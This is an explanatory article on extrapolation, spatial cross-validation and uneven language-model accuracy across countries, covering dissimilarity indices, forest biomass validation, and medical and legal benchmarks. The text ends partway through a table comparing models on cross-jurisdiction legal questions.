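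The modeller first standardizes each predictor by subtracting its training mean and dividing by its training standard deviation. The next step is to multiply the result by the predictor's importance, *w*. For a random forest, an algorithm that averages many decision trees, importance is the increase in the model's error when someone randomly shuffles that predictor's values. The distance between two sites *a* and *b* is then

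*d(a, b)* = √ Σ *w*² (*z*ₐ − *z*ᵦ)²,

where the *z* values are the standardized predictors and the sum runs over all of them. Finally, the modeller finds the nearest training site and divides its distance by the mean distance between all pairs of training sites:

dissimilarity index = distance to the nearest training site / mean distance among training sites.

A site with the same predictor values as a training site scores 0. A score above 1 means the nearest training site is further away than two training sites typically are from each other.

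Suppose temperature has an importance of 2 in the plant model, rainfall has an importance of 1, and the mean distance among training sites is 2.5. The training site nearest the warm, wet site has a temperature of 16.1 °C and 970 mm of rain. The two sites differ by 0.6 standard deviations in temperature and 1.6 in rainfall, which become 1.2 and 1.6 after weighting. The distance is √(1.2² + 1.6²) = 2.0, so the index is 2.0 / 2.5 = 0.8. The table adds the other two sites, assuming that the hot site's nearest neighbour has the same rainfall and a temperature of 20 °C, and that the warm, dry site has a very close neighbour.

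| Site | MESS | ExDet | Dissimilarity index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot and dry: 26 °C, 550 mm | −40 | −0.40 | 1.2 |
| Warm and wet: 18.5 °C, 1,450 mm | 10 | 5 | 0.8 |
| Warm and dry: 18.5 °C, 550 mm | 10 | 0.26 | 0.1 |

If the model ignored rainfall, the warm, wet site would score close to 0, because several training sites have almost the same temperature. That score is a reasonable description of the model, but if rainfall matters to the plant and the model has failed to learn this, the index will be low even though the site differs from the training sites in a way that affects the plant. The weights also differ between algorithms, so a prediction that averages several models has no single index.

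Meyer and Pebesma use cross-validation to decide which scores are too high. In cross-validation, a modeller divides the training sites into groups, holds out one group at a time, fits the model to the rest and measures the error on the held-out group. For each training site, Meyer and Pebesma calculate the dissimilarity index to the nearest training site outside its own group, which shows how much the site differed from the data used to fit the model when it was held out. They set the threshold at the 95th percentile of these values, and the sites on the new map that don't exceed it form the area of applicability.

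The area of applicability is the area where the cross-validation error should hold on average. *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (Meyer, Milà and colleagues, 2024), which describes free software for the method, says more cautiously that the estimated performance "may hold" there.

Meyer and Pebesma chose the 95th percentile by experiment. They invented an environmental variable that depended on six climate variables, so they knew its true value everywhere in Europe. They made 81 versions of it and paired each with four sample sizes of between 25 and 100 randomly placed sites. Drawing three random samples for each pairing gave them 972 prediction tasks. They trained a random forest on each task and compared six thresholds. At the 95th percentile, the cross-validation error differed from the true error inside the area by an average of only 0.002, for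 a variable that ran from 0 to 1 in their illustrated example. Outside the area, the true error was considerably larger than the cross-validation error.

Because the threshold comes from the test, an easier test produces a smaller area. One simulation used training data from 500 sites in 50 tight clusters. Holding out random sites gave a typical error of 0.021, because almost every held-out site had a near-identical neighbour in the training data. Holding out whole clusters gave an error of 0.039 and a considerably larger area of applicability. The true errors inside the two areas were 0.024 and 0.043, close to each test's estimate. An area of applicability can therefore be interpreted only alongside the error estimate from the same test.

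Meyer and Pebesma acknowledge that some choices in the method have no firm justification. For example, replacing rainfall with its logarithm would leave a random forest's predictions unchanged but could change the area of applicability considerably.

### Counting similar training sites

The dissimilarity index uses only the nearest training site, so a new site with one similar neighbour can score the same as a site with 50, even though the lone neighbour may be an oddity or an error in the data. *Estimation of local training data point densities* (Schumacher, Knoth and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by counting the training sites whose distance from the new site, on the same scale as the dissimilarity index, is within the threshold for the area of applicability. This count is the new site's local data point density. A site with a count of at least 1 is inside the area, but a count of 1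 is very little support.

By 2025 the software's default threshold had changed to the highest dissimilarity index found in cross-validation after removing outliers. Outliers here are values more than 1.5 times the interquartile range above the 75th percentile.

Schumacher and colleagues counted the similar training plots for each location on a map of plant species richness in South America, built from 703 plots. The counts ranged from 0 to 163, with an average of 50. In the western Amazon, the dissimilarity index was low, which suggested familiar conditions, but the predictions there depended on few similar plots. The low count suggests that errors there are larger than the index implies, but nobody has the true richness of every location to check this against.

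### Whether the scores predict error

In one of their simulations, Meyer and Pebesma compared the dissimilarity index with the true error at every point on the map of Europe. The model had 50 training sites and a cross-validation error of 0.08. The true error was 0.07 inside the area of applicability and 0.38 outside it, and the correlation between predicted and true values was 0.97 inside and 0.16 outside. Across the whole map, the dissimilarity index correlated at 0.71 with the size of the error. Without the importance weights, this fell to 0.62, so the weights helped somewhat, but distance alone accounted for most of the correlation.

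A more common way to estimate uncertainty is to measure how much predictions vary across the trees in a random forest. In this simulation, that variation did not match the pattern of true errors. Each tree predicts a constant value beyond the range of the training data, so the trees' predictions can be close together and all be wrong. Similar predictions from models built from the same data are therefore weak evidence that any of those models applies to a new place.

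Schumacher and colleagues tested their count on the same kind of invented variable, with 100 training sites. When the sites were randomly placed, cross-validation gave an error of 0.05, but the true error across Europe was 0.10. Inside the area of applicability, which covered 90% of the map, the true error was only 0.044, so the remaining 10% had raised the overall error. When the sites were clustered, cross-validation gave an error of 0.11, and the true error inside the area of applicability, which covered 96% of the map, was 0.078.

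They also used each index to predict the size of errors inside the area of applicability. They fitted a curve to the cross-validation errors and compared its predictions with the true errors, averaged over sites with similar scores. The dissimilarity index explained 57% of the variation in error for the random sites and 40% for the clustered ones. The count explained 74% and 71%. These percentages are for groups of sites, so the count would predict the error at any single site less accurately. In some areas of the clustered map, it greatly overestimated the error.

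The two studies provide less independent support than they seem to, because the invented variable in the 2025 study has the same settings as the one in Meyer and Pebesma's detailed example. That variable is a smooth, exact function of climate, so gaps in the training data cause most of the error. Both teams expect the indices to predict error less well when the predictors explain less of the outcome.

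*Data from: How far can I extrapolate my species distribution model?* describes a broader test on 760 virtual species with different tolerances, sample sizes and degrees of spread. The test applied each of six indices, including MESS, ExDet, MOP and the area of applicability, to 4,560 models. Discarding predictions at unfamiliar sites substantially improved the results, whichever index identified those sites. For a modeller who uses no index, adopting any of them probably matters more than choosing the best one.

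Qiao and colleagues recommend measuring environmental similarity before every transfer, based on results from their own virtual species. The evidence from real species is more mixed, since the two large studies of invasive species found no clear benefit from similar conditions.

Unfamiliar conditions can even make prediction easier. In *Species distribution model predictability doesn't always decline under novel temperature conditions*, Allyn, Brodie and colleagues simulated two kinds of marine animal off the Californian and northeastern coasts of the United States. They fitted models to sea temperatures from 1985 to 2004, then predicted the animals' distributions for each month from 2005 to 2020. Overall, the models did worse as conditions became more novel, but they sometimes did better when the novel temperatures were close to the animal's optimum. An index of unfamiliarity measures only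 how far a site is from the training data, not how the species responds to the new conditions.

### What the indices cannot detect

All of these indices compare inputs from the new region with inputs from the training region, and none uses observed outcomes from the new region. The dissimilarity index also uses importance weights, but those come from the training region too. The indices can therefore detect covariate shift but not concept shift. If a plant species avoids temperatures in a new country that it prefers at home, every index gives the same score as it would if the species' preferences had not changed. Meyer and Pebesma state that anyone who transfers a model assumes that the relationships it learned still hold.

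The simulations could not test this assumption, because each invented variable followed one rule across the whole of Europe. Real invasions suggest that it often fails. Nguyen and Leung's models often predicted invaded ranges badly, even though an index based on each predictor's range would have classed most of the sites there as familiar. An index also cannot detect a condition that nobody supplied as a predictor, such as soil in a climate-only model.

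The indices also don't account for errors in the training data. The cane toad study had no toad records from the far north of the Northern Territory, probably because few people had surveyed that remote area. Local knowledge suggested that toads lived there. Some models used background points from across the region, so its hot, humid climate counted as sampled. The more flexible models then wrongly learned that toads become rarer in the hottest places. If a modeller calculates MESS using the same background points, that climate counts as familiar even though the model's information about it is wrong.

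A high score is therefore a reason to distrust a prediction, but a low score is only a weak reason to trust one. A modeller needs some observed outcomes from the new place to find out whether the relationship itself has changed.

### A yes/no threshold or a graded score

Ecologists present these scores in different ways. *Estimating Geographical Variation in the Risk of Zoonotic Plasmodium knowlesi Infection*, a study of a malaria parasite that people catch from monkeys, converted its MESS scores into a map with two categories, interpolation and extrapolation. *Integrated approach to model distribution and assess habitat suitability of killifish species* used three categories: strong extrapolation for scores below −10, moderate extrapolation for scores from −10 up to 0, and familiar conditions for scores of 0 or more.

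In the plant example, a site at 20.5 °C has a MESS score of −3 and a site at 26 °C has a score of −40. The malaria study's map would put both in the same category, while the killifish study's map would separate them. According to the dsmextra documentation, a prediction just outside the sampled conditions is likely to be more reliable than one far outside them, which is a reason to separate the two sites. But the killifish study chose its −10 boundary for its own purposes, and a different boundary would have produced a different map.

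The main argument for a threshold is that people act on maps. A conservation planner has to decide whether to use a prediction at a given site, and a colour scale doesn't provide a cutoff for that decision. Other researchers may also use the map as input to their own models. Global soil maps, for example, have been used to map soil organisms, and errors in the soil maps carry over into the organism maps. Meyer and Pebesma advise treating predictions outside the area of applicability with extreme care or leaving them out.

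The choice of threshold is harder to justify. A threshold at the 95th percentile always excludes about 5% of the training sites, however good or bad the model is. Meyer and Pebesma recommended it with reservations because all 972 of their simulations shared a similar design. The software has since adopted a different rule. In the test with 760 virtual species, the performance of one index depended on where the researchers set its threshold.

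Prediction error also varies among sites within the threshold, so a single error figure for the whole area is too optimistic for some sites and too pessimistic for others. In Schumacher and colleagues' simulations, sites inside the area of applicability with few similar training sites had errors above the cross-validation estimate, while sites with many had errors well below it. Allyn and colleagues found that performance began to decline before the new conditions were distinguishable from the old ones.

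The curve that Schumacher and colleagues fitted offers a way to combine the two approaches, because it converts each site's score into an expected error and users can then decide how much error to accept. Someone choosing where to search for a rare plant might accept a large error, because a wasted trip does little harm, but someone deciding which forest to clear should not.

But the curve is fitted to errors observed in cross-validation, and there are few or none of these outside the area of applicability. A precise expected error for a site with no similar training data would be an extrapolation. Schumacher and colleagues keep the yes/no boundary partly because it clearly shows where the model applies. The most defensible map would show an expected error for each site inside the boundary and no number outside it.

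## Spatial autocorrelation: why test scores overstate a model's reach

The expected errors on such a map come from cross-validation, so they depend on how the modeller chooses the test sites. Many modellers choose them at random, which would be fine if the sites were independent. But places close together tend to be alike. A patch of dense forest, for example, usually borders more dense forest. This tendency, called spatial autocorrelation, can make a model look accurate in areas where nobody has tested it.

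### How far the resemblance extends

A common measure of autocorrelation is Moran's *I*, which compares each site with its neighbours:

*I* = (*n* / *W*) × Σ *w*ᵢⱼ (*x*ᵢ − *x̄*)(*x*ⱼ − *x̄*) / Σ (*x*ᵢ − *x̄*)².

Here *n* is the number of sites, *x̄* is their average value, *w*ᵢⱼ is 1 if two sites are neighbours and 0 if they aren't, and *W* is the sum of these weights. Two neighbours raise *I* if both are above average or both are below it. Suppose six plots along a road hold 100, 100, 100, 300, 300 and 300 tonnes of wood per hectare. Four of the five neighbouring pairs match, and *I* is 0.6. If the values alternated between 100 and 300, *I* would be −1. With many sites and no autocorrelation, *I* is close to zero. Ecological data almost always give a positive value, according to the documentation of BORG, a software package that checks data for such structure.

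A variogram shows how far the resemblance extends, which Moran's *I* does not. To draw one, a modeller takes all pairs of sites a given distance apart, calculates half the average squared difference between their values, and repeats this for other distances. The curve usually rises and then levels off at a distance called the range, beyond which two sites are no more alike than two distant ones. In *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*, Ploton, Mortier and colleagues (2020) found a range of about 120 km for the weight of trees per hectare in central African forests, and about 250 to 500 km for the climate, terrain and satellite variables they used as predictors.

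### Near-copies in the test set

Suppose an ecologist has 100 forest plots in 10 widely separated clusters of 10. In ordinary ten-fold cross-validation, the ecologist holds out 10 random plots at a time and trains on the other 90. On average, about eight of the nine neighbours in a test plot's cluster are in the training data. A model that simply copied the value of the nearest training plot would score well but be useless in the gaps between clusters, which may be most of the map.

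Meyer and colleagues illustrate this with plant surveys in South America. Unsurveyed parts of the continent are generally much farther from the nearest plot than the plots are from each other. Random cross-validation therefore measures how well the model reproduces the survey data. A split that held out more distant plots gave much worse scores.

Clustering also means that the 100 plots carry less information than 100 independent ones. Let *m* be the number of plots in each cluster and *ρ* the correlation between plots in the same cluster. Each plot's value then varies together with those of *m* − 1 others, which multiplies the variance of the overall average by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. The effective sample size is the number of independent plots that would give an equally precise average:

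effective sample size = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*).

With a correlation of 0.8, the effective sample size is 100 / (1 + 9 × 0.8) = 100 / 8.2, or about 12 plots. Surveying 100 plots in each of the same 10 clusters would raise it only to 12.5, whereas adding 10 new clusters of 10 plots would double it. The BORG documentation gives a similar example of a dense grid, where 1,000 observations may be worth only about 100 independent ones if the study area is 200 km across and the autocorrelation range is 50 km.

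Correcting the sample size widens the margin of error, but it doesn't remove the near-copies from the test set, so the score itself is still too high.

### Holding out blocks and regions

*Cross-validation strategies for data with temporal, spatial, hierarchical, or phylogenetic structure* (Roberts, Bahn and colleagues, 2017) recommends splitting such data into blocks. The modeller divides the map into contiguous areas, holds out one area at a time and trains on the rest. When the areas are countries, islands or other natural regions, this is called leave-one-region-out cross-validation. Another version holds out a single site and drops every training site within a chosen distance of it, called the buffer.

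Roberts and colleagues tested these methods on 100 simulated landscapes, each a grid of 2,500 cells, in which a species' abundance depended on four autocorrelated environmental variables. They fitted a random forest to each landscape and measured its true error by applying it to the other 99. Random splits greatly underestimated this error, while blocks and buffers came much closer. The model's errors were correlated over about 10 cells. A buffer of that width was enough, but blocks had to be substantially larger, probably because sites at the edge of a block still have neighbours in the training data.

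Blocks can be individuals as well as areas on a map. Roberts and colleagues also modelled the habitat choices of 43 female elk in Alberta from satellite tracking. When they split the recorded positions at random, every elk contributed to both the training and test data, and the model appeared outstanding. When they held out whole elk, its scores were notably lower and varied much more. The scores fell no further when the held-out elk also lived in separate areas. In this case, the dependence came from the individual animal, so the animal was the right block.

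Random splits also fail to expose predictors that merely share a spatial pattern with the outcome, as the paintings did. Roberts and colleagues give the example of a lizard that spread gradually through an archipelago from one island, so that nearby islands have similar lizard populations as well as similar climates. A model that used climate only as a proxy for which islands are close together would pass a random test, because the same pattern appears in both the training and test data.

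But blocking can make a test too hard. If the southernmost block contains all the hot sites, holding it out forces the model to extrapolate. The test then overestimates the error for someone who needs predictions only for conditions that the full data cover.

### Forest biomass in central Africa

Ploton and colleagues showed how much the choice of test can matter. They combined surveys of 11.8 million trees in five central African countries into about 60,000 squares of one square kilometre each. They trained a random forest to predict each square's biomass, the weight of its trees per hectare, from nine satellite and 27 environmental variables. In the table, *R*² is the share of variation in biomass that the model explains.

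| Test | *R*² | Typical error (tonnes per hectare) |
|---|---|---|
| Random ten-fold cross-validation | 0.53 | 56.5 |
| Holding out 44 geographic clusters in turn | 0.14 | 77.5 |
| No model: always predicting the training average | – | 82 |

The model seemed to explain more than half of the variation under the random test, but it was barely better than predicting the same average everywhere under the spatial test. Ploton and colleagues also used buffers to see how quickly accuracy declined with distance from the training data. *R*² was 0.50 with no buffer, about 0.15 when the nearest training square was 50 km away, and almost zero beyond 100 km.

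A random forest that used only each square's coordinates did about as well as the full model at every distance. The 36 predictors could also be used to estimate a square's location to within about 25 km. So the model probably used them mainly to identify where a square was, and predicted its biomass from that of its neighbours.

This may help explain why two widely used maps of tropical forest carbon show opposite regional patterns in central Africa, even though both came from models with good validation scores. Other researchers have suggested clouds in the satellite images or differences in the training data as reasons. Ploton and colleagues argue that random validation hid the models' weakness.

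Other maps have similar gaps between their random and spatial test scores. *Moving Beyond Spatial and Random Cross-Validation in Environmental Modelling* (Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer, 2026) cites a global map of soil nematodes whose *R*² fell from 0.46 under a random test to 0.19 under a spatial one. For a global map of leaf area relative to leaf weight, *R*² fell from 0.62 to 0.30.

### The case against spatial cross-validation

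A lower score isn't necessarily more accurate. Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021), in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*, point out that a map's accuracy is an average over every location on it. Many of those locations may be close to a training site, where predictions are good, so a test that excludes them measures accuracy only on the difficult part of the map.

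They took an existing biomass map of part of the Amazon basin, 928 km by 1,642 km, and treated it as the truth. They drew 500 training sites from it, fitted a random forest, and compared each validation method's estimate of the error with the actual error over the whole map. They did this 500 times for each of three ways of choosing the sites. Random cross-validation was almost exactly right when the sites were spread evenly or at random, but it underestimated the error when they were clustered. The two spatial methods overestimated the error in all three cases, and the buffered one did so severely. Its buffer had a radius of 350 km, so it could remove up to a quarter of the study area around each test site.

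Wadoux and colleagues recommend a probability sample instead. The modeller picks new test sites at random, giving every location a known, non-zero probability of selection, and measures the outcome at each site. Some of these sites will be close to training sites, but only in proportion to how much of the map is. The estimate of the model's accuracy is therefore unbiased whether or not the data are autocorrelated. Ecologists often can't afford such a sample or can't reach the sites, so they have to split the data they already have.

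The results from central Africa and the Amazon are compatible. Ploton and colleagues' squares lay in dense clusters with large unsampled areas between them, and Wadoux and colleagues also found random cross-validation too optimistic for data clustered this way. The two teams disagree mainly about what the score should describe. Estimating the average error of an evenly sampled map requires a different test from estimating the model's error 100 km from the nearest data.

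### Matching the test to the use

*Nearest neighbour distance matching Leave‐One‐Out Cross‐Validation for map validation* (Milà, Mateu and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that serves both purposes. Suppose half the locations on a map are within 10 km of a training site and the other half are about 60 km from one. A test is too easy if nearly all the test sites have a training site within 2 km, and too hard if none has one within 100 km. The method holds out one site at a time and removes some of its neighbours from the training data. It removes just enough of them that the distances from test sites to their nearest training sites have the same distribution as the distances from the map's locations to the nearest sites in the full training data.

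Because that method fits a new model for every site, it is slow with large datasets. *kNNDM CV* (Linnenbrink, Milà and colleagues, 2024) adapts it to hold out groups of sites. The algorithm checks whether the training sites are clustered relative to the map and, if they aren't, splits them at random. Otherwise, it tries many ways of grouping neighbouring sites and keeps the one whose distances best match those on the map. With 4,000 strongly clustered sites, this cut the time needed from 4.8 days to 1.2 minutes.

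The method was tested on an invented variable for the Iberian Peninsula, using 100 training sites in five arrangements. It gave reasonably reliable error estimates in all five, while random splits failed for clustered sites and spatial splits usually overestimated the error. The more the distances in the test differed from those on the map, the worse the error estimate was, and this mismatch explained 60% or more of the variation in how far off the estimates were.

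In 2026, Linnenbrink and colleagues repeated the Amazon simulation and added a case in which all the training sites were in one region and the predictions were for another. The matched test was reliable for the other arrangements, but in the new region every form of cross-validation overstated the model's accuracy. Distances can be matched only if the data contain sites that are far enough apart and different enough. Linnenbrink and colleagues therefore advise reporting accuracy only within the area of applicability.

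The evidence for matching comes mostly from simulations by one group of researchers, since Hanna Meyer is an author of all three papers. But the principle behind matching is hard to dispute. A test score is informative about a use only if the test is about as difficult as that use.

### Dependence among questions for language models

Questions in a language-model benchmark can resemble each other, just as neighbouring plots do. For example, MGSM is a set of 2,500 school mathematics questions. Professional translators produced it by translating 250 English problems into ten languages, according to *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025). A model that misunderstands a problem in Spanish will often get it wrong in German too.

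Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, measured this dependence using Anthropic's models. Treating the 2,500 questions as independent gave a standard error of 0.86 percentage points. Treating each problem and its translations as a cluster gave 1.62 points, 1.88 times as large. The effective sample size is therefore 2,500 / 1.88², or about 700 questions, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28 within each cluster. The effect was stronger for DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Grouping questions by passage tripled the standard error, so the full set is about as informative as 1,000 independent questions.

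This correction doesn't make the benchmark a test of local knowledge. Recent models average above 90% on MGSM, but the answer to a school mathematics problem is the same in every country. A question about Californian deposits translated into Japanese tests whether a model understands Japanese, but doesn't measure how well it knows Japanese law. If the English original was in the training data, the translation may also be nearly the same as something the model has already learned.

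A benchmark taken from one country's exams has a more serious problem. Suppose someone uses a model's score on 1,000 questions from one medical licensing exam to estimate its average accuracy across all countries. All the questions then belong to a single cluster. Even if the correlation between questions from the same country were only 0.05, the 1,000 questions would provide about as much information as 20 questions, each from a randomly chosen country. Measuring the actual correlation would require questions from several countries. Training the model on some of the exam's questions and testing it on others doesn't help, because both sets come from the same country.

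An average score on a benchmark that covers many countries can hide poor accuracy in some of them, just as good average calibration can hide bad calibration in one place. If most of the questions are about the United States, the average is a reasonable guide for users who mostly ask about that country, but it could badly mislead a health ministry in Ghana.

Wadoux and colleagues' solution works well here. A company that runs an AI system can draw a random sample of the questions its users ask and pay local experts to check the answers, without knowing how close each question is to the training data. To get a usable figure for each country, it should sample each country separately. A hundred independent questions per country give a margin of error of at most about 10 percentage points, and 1,000 reduce it to about 3.

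*MAPLE* (Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos, 2026) presents a benchmark with this kind of balance. For each of 17 countries, it has 1,000 questions that name the country, so Jamaica counts as much as the United States. However, a language model wrote the questions about topics in English-language news, so they aren't a random sample of what people in those countries ask.

### Holding out a whole region from a language model

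The closest equivalent of leave-one-region-out cross-validation would be to remove all text about one country, such as Kenya, before pre-training, and then ask the trained model questions about that country. Repeating this for other countries would require a new training run each time, which would be extremely expensive for a large model. It would also be hard to find all the relevant text, because facts about Kenya appear in articles about trade, medicine and athletics from all over the world.

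Outside researchers also can't inspect the training data, so they can't measure the distances that the matching methods depend on. A researcher who asks a commercial model about Kenyan tenancy law can't tell whether the model learned from thousands of pages on the subject or from none. A correct answer could be a successful inference from other countries' laws or a near-copy of a page in the training data.

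Even a perfect test of this kind would underestimate a model's accuracy for many purposes. A model trained on no text about California could only guess that a landlord there has 21 days to return a deposit, because the laws of other countries give no basis for inferring it. But commercial models have probably been trained on at least some text about almost every country. A test closer to actual use would remove different amounts of text about a country and measure how accuracy changes.

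Researchers have run partial versions of the test, though none of those described here scored practical advice. Mukherjee and colleagues came closest, because they held regions out of pre-training. They trained eight small models, of a billion parameters each, on news from three of four continents. Leaving out a continent made the models worse at predicting the text of its news articles, and labelling each article with its web address, country and continent did not make up for the missing data. The researchers sorted articles by place of publication, so news from the other continents could still mention the missing one.

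Other researchers have left regions out only when training a probe, a simple model that predicts something like a city's coordinates from a language model's internal activity. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) notes that a random split of cities tests a probe only on new cities from familiar groups. It also tests probes on whole continents left out of their training. With the random split, language models did better than simple word statistics mostly because they put places in the right country. Within countries, every method ordered places poorly. *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023) left individual countries out of a probe's training data. The probe still placed a missing country correctly relative to others, but the paper concludes that the probe had memorized absolute positions. In both studies, the language models' training data still included the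 places left out of the probes' training.

In *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned, or further trained, seven open models to predict how people in 46 countries answered a survey about values. They then tested the models on two groups of countries left out of the fine-tuning. One group had eight African countries and the other had 11 middle-income countries from around the world, with Nigeria and Morocco in both. On survey questions used in training, one of the Llama 3 models scored 0.88 for the African group and 0.89 for the middle-income group, where 1 is a perfect prediction. Before fine-tuning, it scored about 0.65 for both.

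Most of this apparent transfer to a missing region did not depend on knowing the country. When Cao and colleagues replaced the country's name in the question with a random one, the fine-tuned model still scored 0.83 for the African countries. People in different countries answer many of the questions in similar ways, so a model can score well by learning the common pattern. As with the biomass map, the score has to be compared with what a model could achieve without local knowledge.

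## Uneven accuracy: how language-model advice varies with place and population

When users name their country, the model no longer has to guess which country's rules apply. It can still get those rules wrong, and may do so more often for some countries than for others. Comparing accuracy between places is difficult because a set of questions about German law may be harder than a set about Californian law. The clearest comparisons keep the question the same and change only the place.

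### US and international medical guidance

*BMJ Best Practice*, a reference work for doctors, publishes some of its articles in both a US and an international edition. For some patients the editions disagree, for example on which drug to try first or which test result should lead to treatment. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues (2026) used a language model to find the important disagreements in 82 pairs of articles. They turned these into 731 patient cases, each with separate sets of correct answers for the US and international editions.

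The team, nearly all of them at Google, gave the cases to seven of the company's Gemini models and told them which region to answer for. One of the seven also graded the answers on a four-point scale, and only answers with the top grade counted as following the guidance. The table shows the averages. Its first two rows are calculated from the changes the paper reports.

| What the models had | US cases | International cases | Gap |
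|---|---|---|---|
| The case and the region | 69% | 58% | 11.1 points |
| Also a web search | 69% | 62% | about 6.5 points |
| Also the matching edition's article | 82% | 77% | 5.4 points |

Searching the web helped with international cases but not with US ones, probably because the models had already learned US guidance better. Supplying the matching article helped with both. Supplying the other region's article lowered scores below those achieved with no article. A search tool that returns an American page for a British patient could therefore make the answer worse.

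Bergamaschi and colleagues also describe answers that sounded local but weren't. A model might refer to NHS services, tell the patient to call 999 and recommend a common intravenous fluid by its British name, Hartmann's solution, but apply an American threshold for diagnosis or treatment. A British reader would have little reason to doubt such an answer.

The gap of 11.1 points applies only to cases where the editions disagree, so the gap across all medical questions is probably smaller. The international edition draws on British, European, Oceanian and American guidelines rather than those of a single country, so a model could follow it closely and still give the wrong advice for Kenya. The automatic grader matched doctors' grades on 89% of 200 cases, but all 200 came from the US edition, so this is weak evidence of how well it grades international answers.

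*A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (Tan, Dai and colleagues, 2026) covered more countries. It used 32,155 recommendations from 3,418 guidelines issued in nine countries and regions, including Canada, Germany, Japan and Hong Kong, and by two international bodies. For each recommendation, a language model wrote a conversation in which a doctor applies it. The team tested eight models, released between April 2024 and August 2025, on two tasks. In the first, the model read the whole conversation and had to identify the recommendation. In the second, the conversation stopped just before the doctor applied the recommendation, and the model had to write the doctor's next reply.

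The models identified 71% to 90% of the recommendations but applied only 22% to 63%. Identification is the easier task because the recommendation is in the text. Identification rates varied modestly by country, with standard deviations of about three to eight percentage points depending on the model, calculated from the variances in the paper.

The models' accuracy varied more by country when they had to name the guideline a recommendation came from. Most did best with guidelines from the United Kingdom, the United States and the World Health Organization. GPT-5 named the correct guideline most often overall, 30% of the time, but it did not lead on guidelines from mainland China. Four of the eight models never correctly named a guideline from the European Society of Neurogastroenterology and Motility, a small specialist body.

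These results are harder to interpret than those from the paired cases, because each issuer contributed different recommendations. Most of the Australian ones concern internal medicine, while 45% of the World Health Organization's concern prevention, the specialty in which the models applied recommendations most often. Results may therefore differ between two issuers because their recommendations cover different specialties.

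Marking schemes can also favour one country. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026), a review, describes an evaluation of a chatbot that gave Indian women information on sexual and reproductive health. The evaluators marked its answers with HealthBench, a widely used medical benchmark. Dietary advice suited to India lost marks because it didn't match a list of fish sold in the United States, and advice on breastfeeding lost marks because it left out US federal law. A developer who changed the chatbot to raise those marks would make it worse for its users.

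### Law in three cities

Curran and colleagues tested language-model advice on the same legal problems in Los Angeles, London and Sydney. They used 100 place-neutral scenarios, 25 each on housing, employment, family matters, and crime or traffic. Each prompt named one of the cities and asked for an answer, the exact provision that supported it and a summary of that provision. This approach, which comparative lawyers call functionalism, compares how different legal systems solve the same practical problem, so the laws themselves don't have to correspond.

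The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which were current in late 2024 and are now several generations old. Each model gave 100 answers for each city, for a total of 300 per city. Two lawyers looked up the cited provisions and judged whether the summaries were accurate.

| City | Accurate | Minor error | Major error | No law cited | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 138 | 64 | 72 | 26 | 0.45 |
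| London | 105 | 52 | 112 | 31 | 0.55 |
| Sydney | 88 | 45 | 138 | 29 | 0.61 |

All three models made the fewest errors for Los Angeles. The error rates count the 86 answers that cite no law as correct, and Gemini gave 75 of them. Excluding all 86 raises the rates to 0.50, 0.61 and 0.68, in the same order.

An error here does not always mean bad advice. One model's answer about a late deposit in Los Angeles correctly gave the landlord's deadline as 21 days but cited subsection (g)(1) of the California Civil Code instead of (h)(1), which the lawyers marked as a minor error. The rate of major errors is probably closer to how often an answer would mislead someone, and it differed more between the cities, at 0.24, 0.37 and 0.46.

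Sydney's error rate was 0.79 for housing questions but 0.41 for employment questions, slightly below the employment rates in Los Angeles (0.43) and London (0.48). Australian employment law is mostly federal, while each state has its own tenancy law. The models cited the federal Fair Work Act 33 times, with an error rate of 0.39. They cited New South Wales's Residential Tenancies Act 32 times and never summarised it accurately.

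Curran and colleagues suggest that models learn the law of larger jurisdictions better because more people write about it online. California has about 39 million people and New South Wales about eight million. But population can't be the whole explanation, because England has more people than California and the models made more errors for London. How a place organizes its laws may also matter. The answers for Los Angeles cited 37 different laws, many of them parts of a few large codes, while those for London cited 78. The scenarios also came from a Reddit forum where many of the writers are American, so the problems may suit American law even without the place names.

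Whatever the cause, error rates differed among the three cities in the study. That sample is too small to predict the rate for Nairobi or Manila, or even for Melbourne, which is in a different state from Sydney.

Accuracy can also vary within a country. *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025) describes older tests of GPT-4, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and Llama 2 on cases from US federal courts. The models did best on cases from circuits on the east and west coasts and tended to do worse on those from the middle of the country.

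### Answers that repeat across samples

Curran and colleagues asked each model every question ten times and evaluated only the most common answer. They also recorded how many of the ten responses matched it word for word. Answers that a model repeated more often were less likely to be wrong.

The correlation looks very strong, at −0.89 for all errors and −0.94 for major ones, but it describes groups of answers rather than single answers. Answers were grouped by how often they had occurred, from once to ten times, and each group's frequency was compared with its error rate. If the error rate fell steadily from 70% in the first group to 40% in the last, the rank correlation would be a perfect −1, yet 40% of the answers the model gave every time would be wrong. For GPT-4o alone, the correlation for all errors was −0.60, which could more easily be due to chance.

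Varying answers are still a useful warning, so a legal service could run each question several times and send those with inconsistent answers to a lawyer. It should not treat a consistent answer as verified, because a model that has learned the wrong rule can repeat it every time. The correlation also combines data from the three cities, so repetition may be a better guide in one city than in another.

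### Newer models and foreign law

*CROSSLEX* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 55 legal issues that can be compared across the laws of China, California and Germany. In one scenario, a 16-year-old buys a paid online membership. In China a guardian may need to ratify the contract, in California the minor may be able to cancel it, and in Germany a legal representative may need to consent to it.

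In the simplest task, the model is given one jurisdiction and has to choose the right conclusion from several options. In the hardest, it gets a pool of conclusions and has to match each jurisdiction to its own. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for six of the models.

| Model | China only | California only | Germany only | All three matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.7 | 98.7 | 97.4 | 86.9 |
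| Qwen3.7-Max | 100 | 100 | 93.5 | 71.8 |
| GPT-5.6 | 100 | 100 | 98.7 | 43.7 |
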